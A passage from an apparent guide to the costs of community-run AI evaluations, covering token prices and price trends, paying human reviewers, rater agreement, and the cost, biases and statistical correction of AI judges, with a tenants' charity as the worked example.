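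More expensive agents weren't reliably more accurate. On 300 web navigation tasks, one agent reached 40% accuracy for $1,577 and another reached 42% for $171. On the GAIA benchmark, an agent that cost $2,828 answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while one that cost $1,686 answered 57.6%. A community that records the cost of every attempt alongside the result when choosing an agent may find a cheaper one that works just as well.

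Agents need repeated runs more than chatbots do, which makes them even more expensive to test. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise its total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The organisers have paused tests of new models to work on reliability. Some of the money is also wasted, because testers pay for tokens even when an attempt runs into errors in the test environment, as around 40% did on two of the benchmarks.

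Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in use when many of these tests were run, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly twice what the top models cost now. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session on the newer Claude Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents, but the example assumes only 50,000 input tokens. Anthropic's batch discount, the easiest saving for chatbot tests, doesn't apply to the agents it hosts, so it may not be available for tests of agents.

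A small community doesn't need a leaderboard, though. To find out whether one agent can fill in a benefits claim, the charity could write 50 claims and run the agent on each three times. At $1.84 an attempt, the 150 attempts would cost $276. Fifty claims would be enough to show that an agent often fails.

### Falling prices and rising bills

AI models keep getting cheaper, even as running the best model gets more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both trends in *The Price of Progress*. They took archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond for science, a set of mock competition problems for mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified for software. The cost of the whole benchmark matters because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it reasons at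 length.

They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

Price is the cost of running the benchmark. Performance is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which accounts for scores being capped at 100%. Because performance is included, β₂ measures how fast the price changes for models with the same score. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 per year multiplies the price by e^−1.67, or 0.19, each year, so the same performance becomes 5.3 times cheaper.

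For GPQA-Diamond questions, the 90% interval for the annual fall in the price of answers runs from 2.4 to 11.5 times. Answers to mathematics questions became 11.7 times cheaper a year. The estimate for software is 4.7 times, but its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the trend as five to ten times a year. These estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. With every model included, the annual falls were smaller, at 3.8 times for GPQA-Diamond, 7.0 for mathematics and 1.6 for software.

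Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by 3 to 18 times a year. This can happen even as computing gets cheaper, because the record-holder keeps changing and a new one may use much more computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the new best model uses a hundred times as much of it, running the best model costs ten times more. The evidence for the rise is thin, since only five to seven models held the record on each benchmark.

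The choice of trend makes a large difference to a budget. The charity's $252 test would cost $25 to $50 next year if its cost followed the falling trend, and about $750 to $4,500 if it followed the rising one.

A community has to test the product its members use. Last year's model may be ten times cheaper to run, but once a company has replaced it in an app, its results no longer describe what renters see. The falling trend therefore doesn't apply to most communities. The rising trend probably overstates their costs, because it comes from the hardest questions researchers could find, where long reasoning raises the score. Few questions about notice periods need that much reasoning, although a model may reason at length anyway.

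A third finding from Gundlach and colleagues applies more closely to the community's situation. Across all the models in their data, regardless of score, the cost of running a benchmark had stayed the same or risen. The charity should plan for next year's answers to cost at least as much as this year's, and check the number of tokens per answer whenever the product changes.

Falling prices do help a group that runs its own chatbot and is content with its present quality. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, costs a tenth as much per token as Claude Haiku 4.5. The answers that cost Chun and Elkins $2.72 would cost about 35 cents on the newer model, even though it counts more tokens for the same text. But switching to a cheaper model means testing again, so the group should set aside part of the saving for that.

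### Apps without an API

Members mostly use apps, and a test through the API only approximates the answers they will get there. OpenAI publishes which models are behind some of the names in ChatGPT. Developers know GPT-6 as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Pro as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also sells API access to a model called chat-latest, listed under ChatGPT, for $5 and $30 per million tokens. The charity could buy 600 answers from it for $11 to $38, depending on how much the model reasons.

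Even when a community tests the right model, the answers may differ from those its members get in an app. An app adds its own instructions and may search the web or draw on earlier conversations. Safety filters can also change which model replies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps automatically pass flagged questions about biology or cybersecurity to another model, while API customers have to set this up themselves. A health charity that tested Claude Fable 5.2 through the API without setting this up could miss the answers its members would get from the other model.

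Some products, such as a chatbot on a council's website, have no public API. Someone has to type in the questions and copy out the replies, and terms of use often forbid using a program to do it. Working by hand avoids token fees, but at two minutes an answer, 3,000 answers would take 100 hours. Which? limited its test to 40 questions for each of six tools, which would take eight hours at the same pace.

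The charity could combine the two methods by running all 200 questions through the API and typing a random 40 of them into each of the five apps. The typing would take less than seven hours. If an app and its API make serious errors at similar rates, the larger API test is a reasonable guide to the app. If they don't, the charity should report the app's results, with their wider margin of error.

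### Renting hardware for open-weight models

A community that wants to test an open-weight model can pay a hosting company by the token or rent the hardware and run the model itself. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes that an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip for running AI models, rents for $2.50 an hour. The same $2.50 buys about 6 million tokens from DeepSeek V3.2. The charity's 3,000 answers need 7.5 million tokens, so paying by the token would cost about $3, little more than renting one H100 for an hour.

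DeepSeek V3.2 is also too large for one chip. The $3.15 that those answers cost by the token would rent an eight-chip machine, at $20 an hour, for less than ten minutes. The charity would probably need longer than that just to download the model and start it. Hosting companies can charge so little because they keep each machine busy with many customers' requests, whereas a community that rents a machine also pays for its idle time.

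Renting hardware makes sense when no company hosts the model, which is likely if a language group has trained or adapted its own. It may also be the only option for a group that can't send confidential casework to an outside company, though removing personal details, as the tenants' charity does, is usually cheaper. Small models don't need rented hardware, because a good laptop can run one with a few billion parameters, though slowly, for the price of the electricity.

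A community can also keep a copy of an open-weight model and put new questions to exactly the same model years later, an advantage that the price per token doesn't reflect. It can't do that with a model that only a company controls. Anthropic, for example, has already retired Claude Opus 4 from its own service, so anyone who wants to repeat an old test on it has to find a cloud provider that still offers it.

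## The cost of community and expert reviewers

The charity can buy its 3,000 answers for about $127, but people still have to decide what a good answer is and read enough answers to know how many are good. If two reviewers each read the same 300 answers, at five minutes an answer, they need 50 hours between them. At pay rates published in 2025 and 2026, those hours cost from about $140 to $10,000, depending on who the reviewers are and where they live.

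### Work for members and work for experts

An evaluation needs people to say what matters, write the questions and rubrics, and grade the answers. Community members are usually the best people to say what matters. The Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, was a partner in Samiksha, the Indian health evaluation. In an example from CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, a woman tells a chatbot, in a mix of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but doesn't want him to go to jail. The chatbot replies in English, citing the law on domestic violence and the officials she can complain to.

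A lawyer who checked only the law would pass that answer, but a helpline counsellor would probably fail it because it ignores her dilemma and her language. Legal knowledge still helps, because a better answer, based on advice from law and justice groups, explains that a court can order the husband not to harm her without sending him to jail.

Members can also write the questions, as long as they draw on their own lives. Samiksha's workers adapted questions from the logs of a working health chatbot. They found most of these straightforward to adapt, but a few required medical knowledge. One was about how to take "the shadow pill", a phrase that a translator without that knowledge can't understand.

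Rubrics usually need both community members and experts. In *Samiksha*, the larger study that followed the pilot, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues describe workshops with 11 experts from community organisations. The health experts said a chatbot shouldn't suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because someone who fears a diagnosis may put off going. Many users would presumably find such an answer helpful. Local experts also corrected assumptions about what people want. A participant from Nagaland, in India's far north-east, said young people there often hope to train in beauty and spa work, while the models recommended technology courses.

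Members can grade whether an answer is clear, whether it fits their circumstances and whether they would act on it, but generally not whether a dose is safe or a legal deadline is correct. Samiksha's workers said accuracy was hard to judge, even though the researchers asked only for a general impression. For the larger study, Bhat and colleagues asked graders whether they would trust the answer, which is a fairer question, although people can trust a wrong answer.

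The advisers at the tenants' charity know both the renters and the law, so the charity needs a lawyer only for points they are unsure about. A patients' group is more likely to have to find a doctor.

### How Samiksha used its workers

Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people on low incomes for digital work, recruited the workers for the Samiksha pilot, which ran from June to August 2025. Hamna and colleagues first asked five health organisations for sample questions with model answers. The organisations wanted to help but could only manage a few hour-long sessions, which left no time to write or grade. The researchers switched to open conversations and drew the topics and grading criteria from their notes. The organisations didn't always agree. One preferred a reassuring answer even if it was slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

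Most of the 15 workers who wrote the 810 questions had previously recorded speech or translated text, and at first they found it hard to invent questions. Coordinators gave them training, examples and individual tutoring. The examples unintentionally influenced what some workers wrote, and several wrote about rat bites after seeing a sample question about snakebite. The workers also adapted 260 questions from the chatbot's logs into Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, which produced another 780 questions. The researchers left all 780 out of the grading because many made little sense outside the original conversation.

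Twenty-three workers, including 12 who had written questions, graded answers from three models: Sarvam-M, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four criteria and recorded a voice note explaining each mark. They also chose the better of two answers and explained their choice aloud. The workers who wrote the questions were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. They could represent young, educated users better than elderly villagers who have never used a chatbot.

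### Human grades and AI grades in Samiksha

The two AI judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, gave nearly everything high marks, while the workers' marks varied at least four times as much relative to their average. Across individual answers, the correlation between the AI and human marks was about 0.13, so the AI marks predicted less than 2% of the variation in the human ones (the square of the correlation). GPT-4o's correlation with the workers was highest on accuracy, at 0.16, and lowest on helpfulness, at 0.09. The two AI judges' marks correlated much more strongly with each other, at about 0.40.

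Inconsistent human grading could explain some of this, and Hamna and colleagues don't report how closely two workers agreed. But the grading would have to be extremely inconsistent to explain all of it. If two workers' marks correlated at only 0.25, an AI judge that perfectly matched the underlying community view would still correlate with one worker's marks at √0.25, or 0.5. For random error alone to lower that to 0.13, two workers' marks would have to correlate at 0.13², or less than 0.02. The AI judges also gave almost everyone top marks, which probably contributed by leaving little variation to compare.

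Humans and AI judges agreed more on average scores than on individual marks. Both put the three models in broadly the same order, with Llama last, but this is weak evidence of agreement because three models can be ordered in only six ways. When choosing between pairs of answers, the workers preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M.

The larger study covered 11 languages and 23,785 questions on health, law, education and finance. Bhat and colleagues collected about 150,000 human assessments and used four AI judges. The human and AI rankings of the models had a Kendall's tau of 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. At 0.27, the two rankings put about 64% of pairs of models in the same order.

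The AI judges and the human graders disagreed most strikingly about GPT-5. The AI judges ranked it first of 14 models, while people grading one answer at a time ranked it last because they found its answers wordy, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India. But only 0.25 points separated first place from last on a scale from 1 to 3, and when people chose between pairs of answers, GPT-5 came second. The human rankings therefore depended heavily on how people were asked to judge. Adding examples of human grades to Sarvam-M's instructions moved GPT-5 from first to sixth in Sarvam-M's ranking, so a modest amount of human grading can improve an AI judge.

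Human and AI grades can agree much better when the task is more clearly defined. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) compared how people and a newer model, GPT-5.1, sorted parts of medical conversations into set categories. Their agreement was 0.80 to 0.85 in English, Hindi and Telugu, though the researchers checked only ten conversations per language. Whether an answer is helpful to a particular family is harder to define than what kind of remark a doctor has made.

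### Reconstructing the Samiksha pilot's bill

Karya's workers received 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 rupees for each grading task. Writing 810 questions and adapting 780 cost 15,900 rupees. Grading 2,430 answers and 2,430 comparisons cost 97,200 rupees if one person did each task. The total is then 113,100 rupees, or about $1,300 at the mid-2025 rate of roughly 87 rupees to the dollar.

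This total depends on two assumptions, because the published account doesn't give the number of graders per answer or define a grading task precisely. Each answer needed four marks and four voice notes, which Karya could have counted as one task or four.

| Assumption | Grading tasks | Total in rupees | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, one task per answer | 4,860 | 113,100 | $1,300 |
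| Two graders, one task per answer | 9,720 | 210,300 | $2,400 |
| One grader, four tasks per answer | 12,150 | 258,900 | $3,000 |
| Two graders, four tasks per answer | 24,300 | 501,900 | $5,800 |

In every version, grading costs much more than writing. The 780 adapted questions that the researchers didn't use cost only about $90, so discarding weak questions before grading is cheap.

The piece rates don't cover the coordinators who trained the workers and reviewed their questions, the researchers who ran the interviews and analysed the results, or the engineers who maintained the platform. The larger study had a coordinator for each language, language experts who checked the questions, and two researchers at every interview. At the pilot's rate, its 150,000 assessments alone would have cost about $35,000. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* credits donors with supporting the organisation's platform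 and training, so a group without such donors couldn't get the same work for 20 rupees a task.

The bill also omits the health organisations' time. If each of the five gave three hours, those 15 hours would have added little at Indian nonprofit wages. The larger study also interviewed 14 organisations without paying them. Hamna and colleagues say they plan to pay such groups as the work expands. Paying them would be one of the cheaper improvements, and would make it easier for organisations that can't spare unpaid staff time to take part.

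### Published pay rates

Doctors' pay varies widely. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of how well models judge what care patients need, paid American doctors $200 an hour and doctors elsewhere $125. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts a health benchmark for Japan, paid doctors about 860,000 yen for roughly 80 hours of work, or about $70 an hour at 155 yen to the dollar. The plan allowed 30 minutes to create each case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers to check it, so checking made up half the planned time.

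Researchers paid doctors much less for some other tests. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, paid Bangladeshi doctors 360 to 450 taka an hour (about $3 to $4), which was 4–30% more than a newly recruited government doctor earned. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 for each comparison of two answers. Each comparison took about 30 minutes, so they earned about $8 an hour, which the paper describes as competitive.

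Published rates for legal work fall in a narrower range. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of legal questions, paid Korean legal experts about $75 for 80 items, which the researchers estimated at two and a half hours of work. That is $30 an hour, about four times the Korean minimum wage. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in legal consultations, paid annotators about $25–40 an hour and legal experts $40–60. Lawyers in private practice in London or Sydney would normally charge several times as much, so the charity is unlikely to hire one at these rates without some goodwill.

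Pay for judging writing is closer to pay for general work. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI-written texts, used 36 graders with at least a bachelor's degree, mostly in subjects such as literature, journalism and education. They earned $10 for scoring nine texts.

A community can also hire members of the public through an online panel. Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid studies, requires its customers to pay participants at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists an additional fee of one third of that pay for academic and nonprofit customers. A panel can supply fluent speakers of widely spoken languages fairly easily, but it may have few or none for a small language.

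The table applies these rates to the charity's 300 answers, each read twice. The Samiksha and *RAVEL* rows multiply a fixed amount per task by 600 readings. The other rows multiply an hourly rate, or the hourly equivalent of a fixed payment, by 50 hours.

| Reviewers | Rate | Cost of 600 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Samiksha pilot workers | 20 rupees a task | $140 |
| Bangladeshi doctors, *BanTMedQA* | $3–4 an hour | $150–200 |
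| Physicians, *ProMedical* | $8 an hour | $400 |
| Graduates judging writing, *RAVEL* | $10 for nine texts | $670 |
| Online panel, Prolific | $8–12 an hour plus fee | $530–800 |
| Korean legal experts, *KoBLEX* | $30 an hour | $1,500 |
| Legal experts, *DLawBench* | $40–60 an hour | $2,000–3,000 |
| Japanese doctors, *JHealthBench-L* | $70 an hour | $3,500 |
| Doctors, *Sense and Sensitivity* | $125–200 an hour | $6,250–10,000 |

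Even at the legal experts' rate, reading a tenth of the answers costs about 16 to 24 times as much as buying all 3,000. Having two experts read every answer would take 500 hours and cost $20,000–30,000, so few evaluators ask people to read everything.

Reading time affects the cost as much as pay does. Doctors took about a minute for each rating on *BanTMedQA*, and the Korean legal experts were expected to average less than two minutes an item. A physician on *ProMedical* took 15 minutes for each answer in a pair. At those speeds, 600 readings would take between 10 and 150 hours. Long rubrics also slow reviewers down. On *ProfBench* (2025), professionals with advanced degrees or similar experience wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task, then checked three answers against every criterion. That makes 45 to 180 yes-or-no decisions per task, each with a short justification. The charity should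 time its reviewers on 20 answers before it commits to a budget.

Writing rubrics can take longer than grading with them. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing 3,108 accepted rubrics. Each took 17.7 minutes on average and cost about $29.50 at $100 an hour. At that pace, writing rubrics for the charity's 200 questions would take 59 hours, compared with 50 hours for grading. A language model wrote rubrics for the same project at about two cents each, but a community would still have to check that such rubrics covered what its members care about.

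The charity can save money by using experts only where it needs them. Suppose two members each read all 300 answers for clarity and usefulness at $12 an hour, which costs $600 if the charity recruits them itself. A lawyer then spends ten hours reading the 60 answers that worry them most and a random 60 of the rest. At $50 an hour, this adds $500, for a total of $1,100. The random answers are essential because members are least likely to flag an answer that is confidently wrong. Even if all 60 were legally sound, the error rate among the answers that nobody flagged could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

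Samiksha's partners similarly took a representative sample of the workers' grades back to experts. CIP reports that the two groups' judgments aligned but gives no figure for the agreement.

### Paying members or asking for volunteers

Payment mainly affects who can take part. Nasla, a Karya worker from Kerala, couldn't go out to work because she was caring for children at home. She had earned $333 from flexible tasks and said she could now meet some of her own and her children's needs. People in her position are often the users evaluators most need to hear from, and they are the least able to work 25 hours without pay. A test graded only by volunteers will overrepresent people with free time and strong opinions about AI.

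Karya's published stories come from workers who did unusually well. By early 2026, it had paid $3.2 million in wages and signed up about 134,600 workers, an average of roughly $24 each. For most of them, evaluation work is at best an occasional supplement to other income.

Fair pay can also improve the grading. Prolific cites research on Mechanical Turk, another online panel, that found fair pay and realistic time limits had a large effect on data quality. Paying a fixed amount per answer rewards speed, since a worker who rereads a long reply when she is unsure earns less per hour. Hourly pay removes that pressure, but someone has to track the time.

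Publishing annotators' pay rates makes underpayment easier to spot. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender in India, Kenya and Nigeria, argues that researchers should report how much they paid annotators, not only that they paid them. Its nine annotators worked 10 to 12 hours each, at consultant rates set by country and level of experience.

Volunteers have advantages beyond saving money. A housing charity's volunteers already know its clients, and they may accept training that a panel worker would refuse. Payments also create paperwork, and in some countries even a small payment can reduce a member's welfare benefits. Some members would rather help their own association for free than become its contractors.

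But if the charity's advisers do the 50 hours of free work during working time, and normally spend an hour on each case, 50 renters go without advice. Volunteers may also stop halfway, or be unavailable when the test has to be repeated for a new model. The Samiksha organisations' limits suggest that a group can reasonably ask for an hour or two of unpaid advice, though it should offer expenses, but should pay for days of grading. The case for paying is stronger still if the results will mainly help an AI company improve its product.

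Reviewing distressing material costs more. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety test, the contractor DesiCrew gave reviewers counselling, scheduled breaks and limits on screen time, and rotated them between tasks. A domestic violence network would need similar protections for its reviewers, whether it paid them or not. Shorter shifts also mean recruiting and training more people to cover the same number of hours.

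### What disagreement adds to the cost

Finding disagreements between readers takes more time than any other part of dealing with them. One reader takes 25 hours to grade 300 answers, and the charity doesn't learn whether another adviser would have given the same grades. A second reader adds 25 hours.

Simple agreement can be misleading. If two advisers each pass 80% of answers at random, they will still agree 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

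κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The graders in *RAVEL* reached 0.71, and those in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* reached 0.68 to 0.72. For the charity's two advisers, a kappa of 0.7 would mean disagreeing on 29 of the 300 answers, or about 10%. A third adviser could settle those in about two and a half hours. A kappa of 0.3 would mean 67 disagreements, which would take about five and a half hours to settle.

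Discussion takes longer than a casting vote. If the two advisers spent ten minutes discussing each of 67 disagreements, they would use 22 hours between them. But they would learn more, because frequent disagreement often means the rubric is vague. Finding that out early saves time. Grading 30 answers separately would take the pair five hours, and they could then rewrite the unclear criteria before starting on the rest.

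Some projects pay for more checking. On *RAVEL*, two people scored each text, then the five graders who agreed most closely with their colleagues rechecked every score due for publication. A third reading of every text would add 25 hours to the charity's 50.

Reading every answer twice isn't always the best use of the advisers' time, because new answers reduce the uncertainty more than second readings do, for the same reason that new questions reduce it more than repeated runs. The charity has 300 answers from five models, or 60 each, which gives a margin of about ±10 points for a model that passes 80% of the time. If the advisers read 600 different answers once instead of 300 twice, each model would have 120 and the margin would fall to about ±7, provided each answer came from a different question. A sensible compromise is to read 500 answers once and another 50 twice, which also takes 600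 readings and still gives a rough measure of agreement.

Samiksha's results support having a second person grade fewer of the answers when the aim is to find the best model. In the larger study, two people graded 30,510 single answers and 54,009 pairs. The rankings from each set of human grades had the same top three models but differed more in the middle ranks.

The charity should have two advisers read every answer about eviction deadlines, where errors are serious, even if one person reads the rest. If each adviser misses one dangerous answer in five, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 25.

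Some disagreements between readers reflect real differences in preference, which a third reader can't resolve. The Samiksha organisations reported that community health workers tended to prefer short answers, while patients and carers liked longer, more reassuring ones. An average of the two would describe neither group well. Reporting the groups separately, with the same margin of error for each, takes twice as many readings, so a community has to decide which differences among its members are important enough to justify the extra work. *Pluralis v0.1* assigned four reviewers to each of its Tamil, Hindi and Indian English groups. At five minutes an answer, four reviewers for each of two groups would raise the charity's reviewing time from 50 hours to 200.

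## The cost of grading with AI judges

Two AI judges can grade all 3,000 of the charity's answers for about $3 to $490 at December 2026 list prices, plus any charge for reasoning. Two legal experts would cost $20,000–30,000. But the charity still has to pay people to check how closely the judges' grades match human grades. The closer the match, the more human reading the charity can safely drop.

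### How a judge grades an answer

For each answer, a program sends the AI judge the renter's question, the answer, one or more criteria from the rubric and, if the question has a right answer, a reference answer from an adviser. The prompt also specifies the reply format, such as "pass" or "fail" for each criterion with a one-sentence explanation. The program then calculates each model's pass rate from the verdicts. The explanations cost little and help advisers quickly check verdicts they doubt.

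Precise criteria leave less to guesswork. An AI judge needs knowledge of tenancy law to apply "the answer is accurate", but it can apply "the answer gives both notice periods, 60 and 90 days" just by reading the answer.

The number of requests to the judge is

judge calls = answers × criteria × judges

With six criteria and two judges, the charity needs 3,000 × 6 × 2 = 36,000 calls, or 6,000 if each call grades all six criteria together. Separate calls keep the judge's view of one criterion from affecting its grade on the next, but the charity pays to send the same question and answer to each judge six times.

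The table uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices and assumes 500 tokens for the question, 500 for the answer, 100 for each criterion, 100 for the general instructions and 100 for each verdict with its explanation. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for high-volume work such as classification. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives off-peak prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens, which the table converts at 7 yuan to the dollar.

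| Judge model, used for both judges | 36,000 calls, one criterion each | 6,000 calls, six criteria each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $6 | $3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $8 | $4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $122 | $56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $490 | $226 |

A judge that reasons for 500 tokens before each of the 36,000 verdicts adds 18 million output tokens, which cost $9 at the lowest price and $720 at the highest. Batch discounts halve these amounts on the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Grading with an expensive judge could still cost the charity several times the $127 it pays for the answers.

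### How PaperBench chose its judge

A more expensive AI judge isn't always better. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics list 8,316 requirements across 20 papers, and experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt at one paper, so OpenAI built an AI judge that checks each requirement with a separate model call.

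Every call to the judge includes the paper, the full rubric, the requirement and the most relevant files from the agent's work. Grading one attempt took about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, so nearly all the tokens were used to reread the same material. To choose a judge, the team graded five attempts by hand and compared five models' grades with its own.

| Judge | Cost per paper | F1 score |
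|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

The F1 score combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The team chose o3-mini, which did almost as well as o1. Grading all 20 papers once cost $1,320 with o3-mini and would have cost $16,600 with o1. The cheapest judge wasn't worth the savings because it did only slightly better than guessing.

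These are March 2025 prices for models that newer ones have since replaced. Claude Haiku 5.5 would process the same tokens for about $30, even at Anthropic's higher rate for long prompts. The method of choosing a judge still suits a small community. If the charity's advisers grade 50 answers by hand, running a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive judge on all six criteria costs about $5 in total.

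### Where judges agree with people

Judges do best when they compare a specific statement with a given text. Giordano and Razniewski gave their judge a statement and ten passages from reference material, and asked whether the passages supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. They tried seven models and chose Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, partly because it agreed with people about as well as any other. It matched human verdicts on 80% of 200 statements. It accepted 91.5% of facts taken from Wikipedia, but only 2.2% when they swapped in a detail from a different subject.

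Many of the judge's mistakes came from grading too strictly. One model described a Portuguese railway line and listed its connections, operator and length, but the judge gave no credit for the fact that the line was a branch line because the answer hadn't used those words. A tenancy judge could make the same mistake with an answer that explains a rule in plain language, which is the kind of answer a renter needs.

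Broad ratings are harder for AI judges to get right. In the same project, another model, Llama 4 Scout, rated topics from 1 to 5 on how informative, unambiguous and suitable they were. Its scores were almost a full point higher than people's. This did little harm when the scores were used to screen out unsuitable topics, but if a community used an AI judge to rate answers for helpfulness, similarly inflated scores could hide most of the differences between models.

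The Samiksha pilot's correlation of 0.13 on questions of culture and everyday life is a strong warning about AI judges, and it comes from languages with at least tens of millions of speakers. A judge probably does worse in a language with a few thousand speakers, because it was trained on far less text in that language, but only a test against speakers' own grades can show how much worse.

Values raise a different difficulty because people disagree about them. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that groups of users consistently prefer different answers. A judge that matches one group's preferences well can't also match those of a group that wants the opposite, so a community has to check the judge against each group separately.

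### Biases that extra judging doesn't remove

AI judges have systematic preferences that averaging over more answers doesn't remove. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, found that most judges favoured whichever of two answers came first. GPT-4 sometimes reversed its choice when the researchers swapped the order. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order. Comparing the charity's five models in pairs on 200 questions would then take 4,000 calls instead of 2,000 and cost about $70 with a top-priced judge.

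Judges also tend to favour long answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers and measured the effect on several judges. The bias score fell from 0.547 for a very small model to about 0.13 for the strongest, so a better judge reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Correcting an AI judge's scores for length can make them less accurate if people also prefer longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction on machine-written summaries, where people had also scored longer ones higher. The correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%. Samiksha's graders, by contrast, complained that GPT-5 was wordy. The charity can't tell whether people prefer longer answers to its questions until renters or advisers have graded some.

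A judge's preference for its own answers matters most when a community is comparing companies' products. The 2023 study had too little data to tell whether judges have this preference. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges* cites later research that found they do, and that they also favour models with related training data. Four of the charity's five models come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so a judge from either company would be grading its own company's work. A judge from a third company is the obvious choice, though it may share training data with those four models.

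Such a bias can easily exceed the differences the charity wants to measure. Suppose a judge scores four of the models 4 points too high and the one from its own maker 12 points too high. The average error is 5.6 points. If the charity subtracts 5.6 from every score, the favoured model still has an unearned lead of 8 points, which is more than the smallest gap the charity can reliably detect with 200 questions, about 7.5 points. The charity therefore has to correct each model's score separately.

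Adding more copies of the same judge barely improves accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a majority vote of five copies of a small model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single copy. The copies made the same mistakes, so the vote corrected very few of them. Using two different judges only partly solves this, since Samiksha's two AI judges agreed with each other much more than with people. A second judge is more useful for finding answers the two disagree on, which an adviser can then read.

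A cheaper way to correct for AI judges' biases is to estimate and subtract them. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fits one statistical model that accounts for answer order, length, self-preference and each judge's severity. Fitting the model takes negligible computing compared with a single round of judging, but someone has to know how to do it.

Raw scores from an AI judge can mislead even when they agree closely with people's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards one model looks statistically significant. In one demonstration, researchers did almost everything right: they used several judges,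 kept a separate set of answers for checking and had two people grade a random sample. They still found a highly significant difference where none existed.

### Correcting a judge with human grades

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines many AI grades with a small number of human ones. The charity takes the judge's average over all of a model's answers and adds the average gap between human and judge on a random sample:

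corrected score = mean of J over all N answers + mean of (H − J) over n answers

Here *J* is the judge's grade, *H* is the human grade and *n* is the number of answers that people read. Suppose the judge passes 88% of a model's answers to the 200 questions. Advisers read 60 of the 200 answers, chosen at random, and pass 48 (80%). The judge passes 54 of the same 60 (90%). The average of *H* − *J* is −10 points, and adding this to 88% gives a corrected score of 78%.

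*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for any number of human and AI grades. Its precision depends on how often the human and AI grades disagree. If the judge and the advisers disagree only on the six answers that make their totals differ, they agree on 90% of the answers. Even then, the margin of error is about ±9 points, compared with ±10 for the 60 human grades alone.

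A weight, λ, sets how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = mean of H over the sample + λ × (mean of J over all answers − mean of J over the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the simple correction. With λ = 0, it ignores the judge. Now suppose the judge has graded so many answers that its overall mean is known exactly. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, and the variance is

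(σ_H² − 2λrσ_Hσ_J + λ²σ_J²) / n

where σ_H and σ_J are the standard deviations of the human and AI grades and *r* is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = rσ_H/σ_J. Putting that value into the formula gives

σ_H²(1 − r²) / n

The average of n human grades has a variance of σ_H²/n. Adding an AI judge reduces that variance by at most a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades. The number of human grades needed for a given margin of error falls by the same fraction. A correlation of 0.13 therefore saves at most 1.7% of the human grading, and a correlation of 0.7 saves at most 49%. Saving 80% requires a correlation of about 0.9.

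Agreement rates make AI judges look better than correlations do. If people and the judge each pass 80% of answers and agree on 80% of them, the correlation is only 0.375 and the saving is at most 14%. For a correlation of 0.7, people and the judge would have to agree on about 90% of answers.

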